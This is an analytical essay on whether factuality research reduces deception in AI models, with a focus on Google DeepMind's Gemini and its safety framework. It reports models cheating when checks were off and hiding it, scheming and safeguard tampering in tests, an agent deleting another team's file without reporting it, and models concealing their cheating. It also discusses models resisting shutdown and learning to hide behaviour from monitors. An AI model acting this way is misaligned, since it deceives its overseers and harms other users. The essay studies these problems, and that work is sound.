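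Shared authors make it likely that ideas passed between the two lines of research. Irving's statement that GopherCite was a step towards debate is better evidence, because it gives the work's purpose. Neither shows that GopherCite, or any other factuality project, made a model less likely to deceive. The connection also looks weaker in later work, because none of the papers on the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, the FACTS benchmarks and SimpleQA Verified has a first author who also co-wrote the plan.

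### How better checking could help

The best argument that factuality research reduces deception is that it can help raters catch false answers, which makes bluffing less rewarding in training. Suppose a model gains one point for a false answer that a rater accepts, loses one point for a false answer that the rater catches, and gets nothing for saying "I don't know". If raters catch 30% of false answers, bluffing gains an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points and training will encourage it, but if they catch 70%, it loses 0.4 points and training will discourage it. Quotations, search-based checkers and AI assistance can all help raters catch more. The raters don't need to know whether a false answer was an error or a lie, because the penalty discourages both.

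A model may learn which topics raters can check. Suppose raters catch every false answer on seven topics out of ten and none on the other three. They catch 70% overall, but a model that can tell the topics apart earns a full point for every false answer on the unchecked three. Better checking then removes deception only from the subjects people can check. The subjects they can't check matter most for supervising very capable systems.

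There is some evidence that models adapt in this way. In *Why do models task game*, researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese model, to make a program draw charts faster without changing how they looked, and to undo its changes if it failed. The model could test its own work, but the automatic check on submitted code was switched off. In one run, the model's written reasoning mentioned several times that the check was off. The model twice undid changes that altered the charts, but eventually submitted a fast version that matched only 7.7% of the original output and didn't mention the mismatch in its description of the work.

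Only 2 of 77 runs ended this way. Even so, the researchers found that the model's beliefs about oversight and about how capable the grader was affected whether it cheated. This supports better checking but also suggests that a model may behave differently when it expects no check.

Debate is meant to extend checking to harder claims, but its results so far are mixed. Shah and colleagues warn that when a check is used as a reward, training a system against the monitor may teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

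### Knowledge and motive

One objection is that a model that knows more can deceive better. A model that never learned when a bridge opened can't knowingly conceal the year, and a complicated deception requires a good understanding of the world and the people in it. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs but be less honest.

That correlation doesn't show that accuracy causes dishonesty, and much factuality research adds no knowledge. Teaching a model to abstain, for example, reduces confident errors without teaching it any new facts. The objection applies mainly to gains that come from making models more capable. But greater capability is a major part of Shah and colleagues' remedy for mistakes, and it is also one of the three conditions for deceptive alignment. Their simplest argument that current models are safe is that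 these models couldn't cause severe harm even if they tried. Greater capability undermines that argument, and they expect that it may soon stop working.

Factuality benchmarks also don't test a model's motives. An honest model would answer a FACTS question correctly, but so would a model trying to win people's trust before misleading them. The benchmarks could still supply questions for a test of lying like the one by Ren and colleagues.

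*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes more direct tests of a model's conduct, designed to detect scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. The researchers give a model ordinary coding tasks in which it also has an opportunity to tamper with a safeguard, though an aligned model would have no reason to do so. They warn that models increasingly recognise tests, which makes the results harder to interpret.

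A reader commenting on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* understood it to have found, among other things, that Gemini 3.1 showed more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 3.0 and 2.5. The Pro models also became more accurate over those three generations on the FACTS questions that test factual recall. The commenter asks whether Gemini 3.1 was less well aligned or just better at recognising opportunities to scheme. Three generations are too few to establish a trend, but in this case better factual recall did not come with less scheming-related reasoning.

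### How often Gemini models cheat

How often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks is a separate measure of their conduct. The AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a public record of its tests in December 2026, and one of them measures this. Most of these cheating rates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, and its figure comes from *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, a French news report on the results.

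| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios, in which each model attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

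Cheating of this kind isn't necessarily deception, because the agent may not have understood that the file mattered. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the deletion would then be a mistake. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such behaviour is a warning about higher-stakes situations. That is plausible, but the rates alone don't establish it.

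The table doesn't show whether the models that cheat most also guess most, because it doesn't include Argon and Carbon, the Gemini 4 models whose guessing rates Artificial Analysis reported. *Why do models task game* offers what its authors call weak evidence of a connection. Across many models, those that cheated more on tasks also tended to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. The authors suggest that some models may have a general tendency to bluff, or that some developers may put less effort into preventing both problems. If the second explanation is right, training a model to stop making up answers would not, by itself, stop it from cheating.

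Developers also cannot rely on a model to report its own cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. The models it quotes came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the finding may not apply to Gemini.

### Deception in Google DeepMind's safety framework

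Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out what the company will do when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the point at which the model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The first version, published in May 2024, dealt mainly with misuse. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added an approach to deceptive alignment.

That September, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its AI safety framework. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, the level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in certain high-stakes situations. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the revised framework also addressed models that might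 try to stop people from shutting them down or modifying them.

iTnews also reported that the company's approach to misalignment had moved beyond exploratory measures. Two months later, however, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still called that approach "exploratory".

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, released in April 2026, groups manipulation with misuse, and misalignment with the risks of AI that does AI research. Like the 2025 plan, it thus separates a person's use of a model to mislead others from a model's own pursuit of unwanted aims. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company also presented its research on manipulation as a study of misuse.

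A model can manipulate people with carefully selected true statements, so it could reach the manipulation threshold without failing a factuality test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses manipulation as a form of misuse and covers cheating and overreach under loss of control, in a separate alignment assessment.
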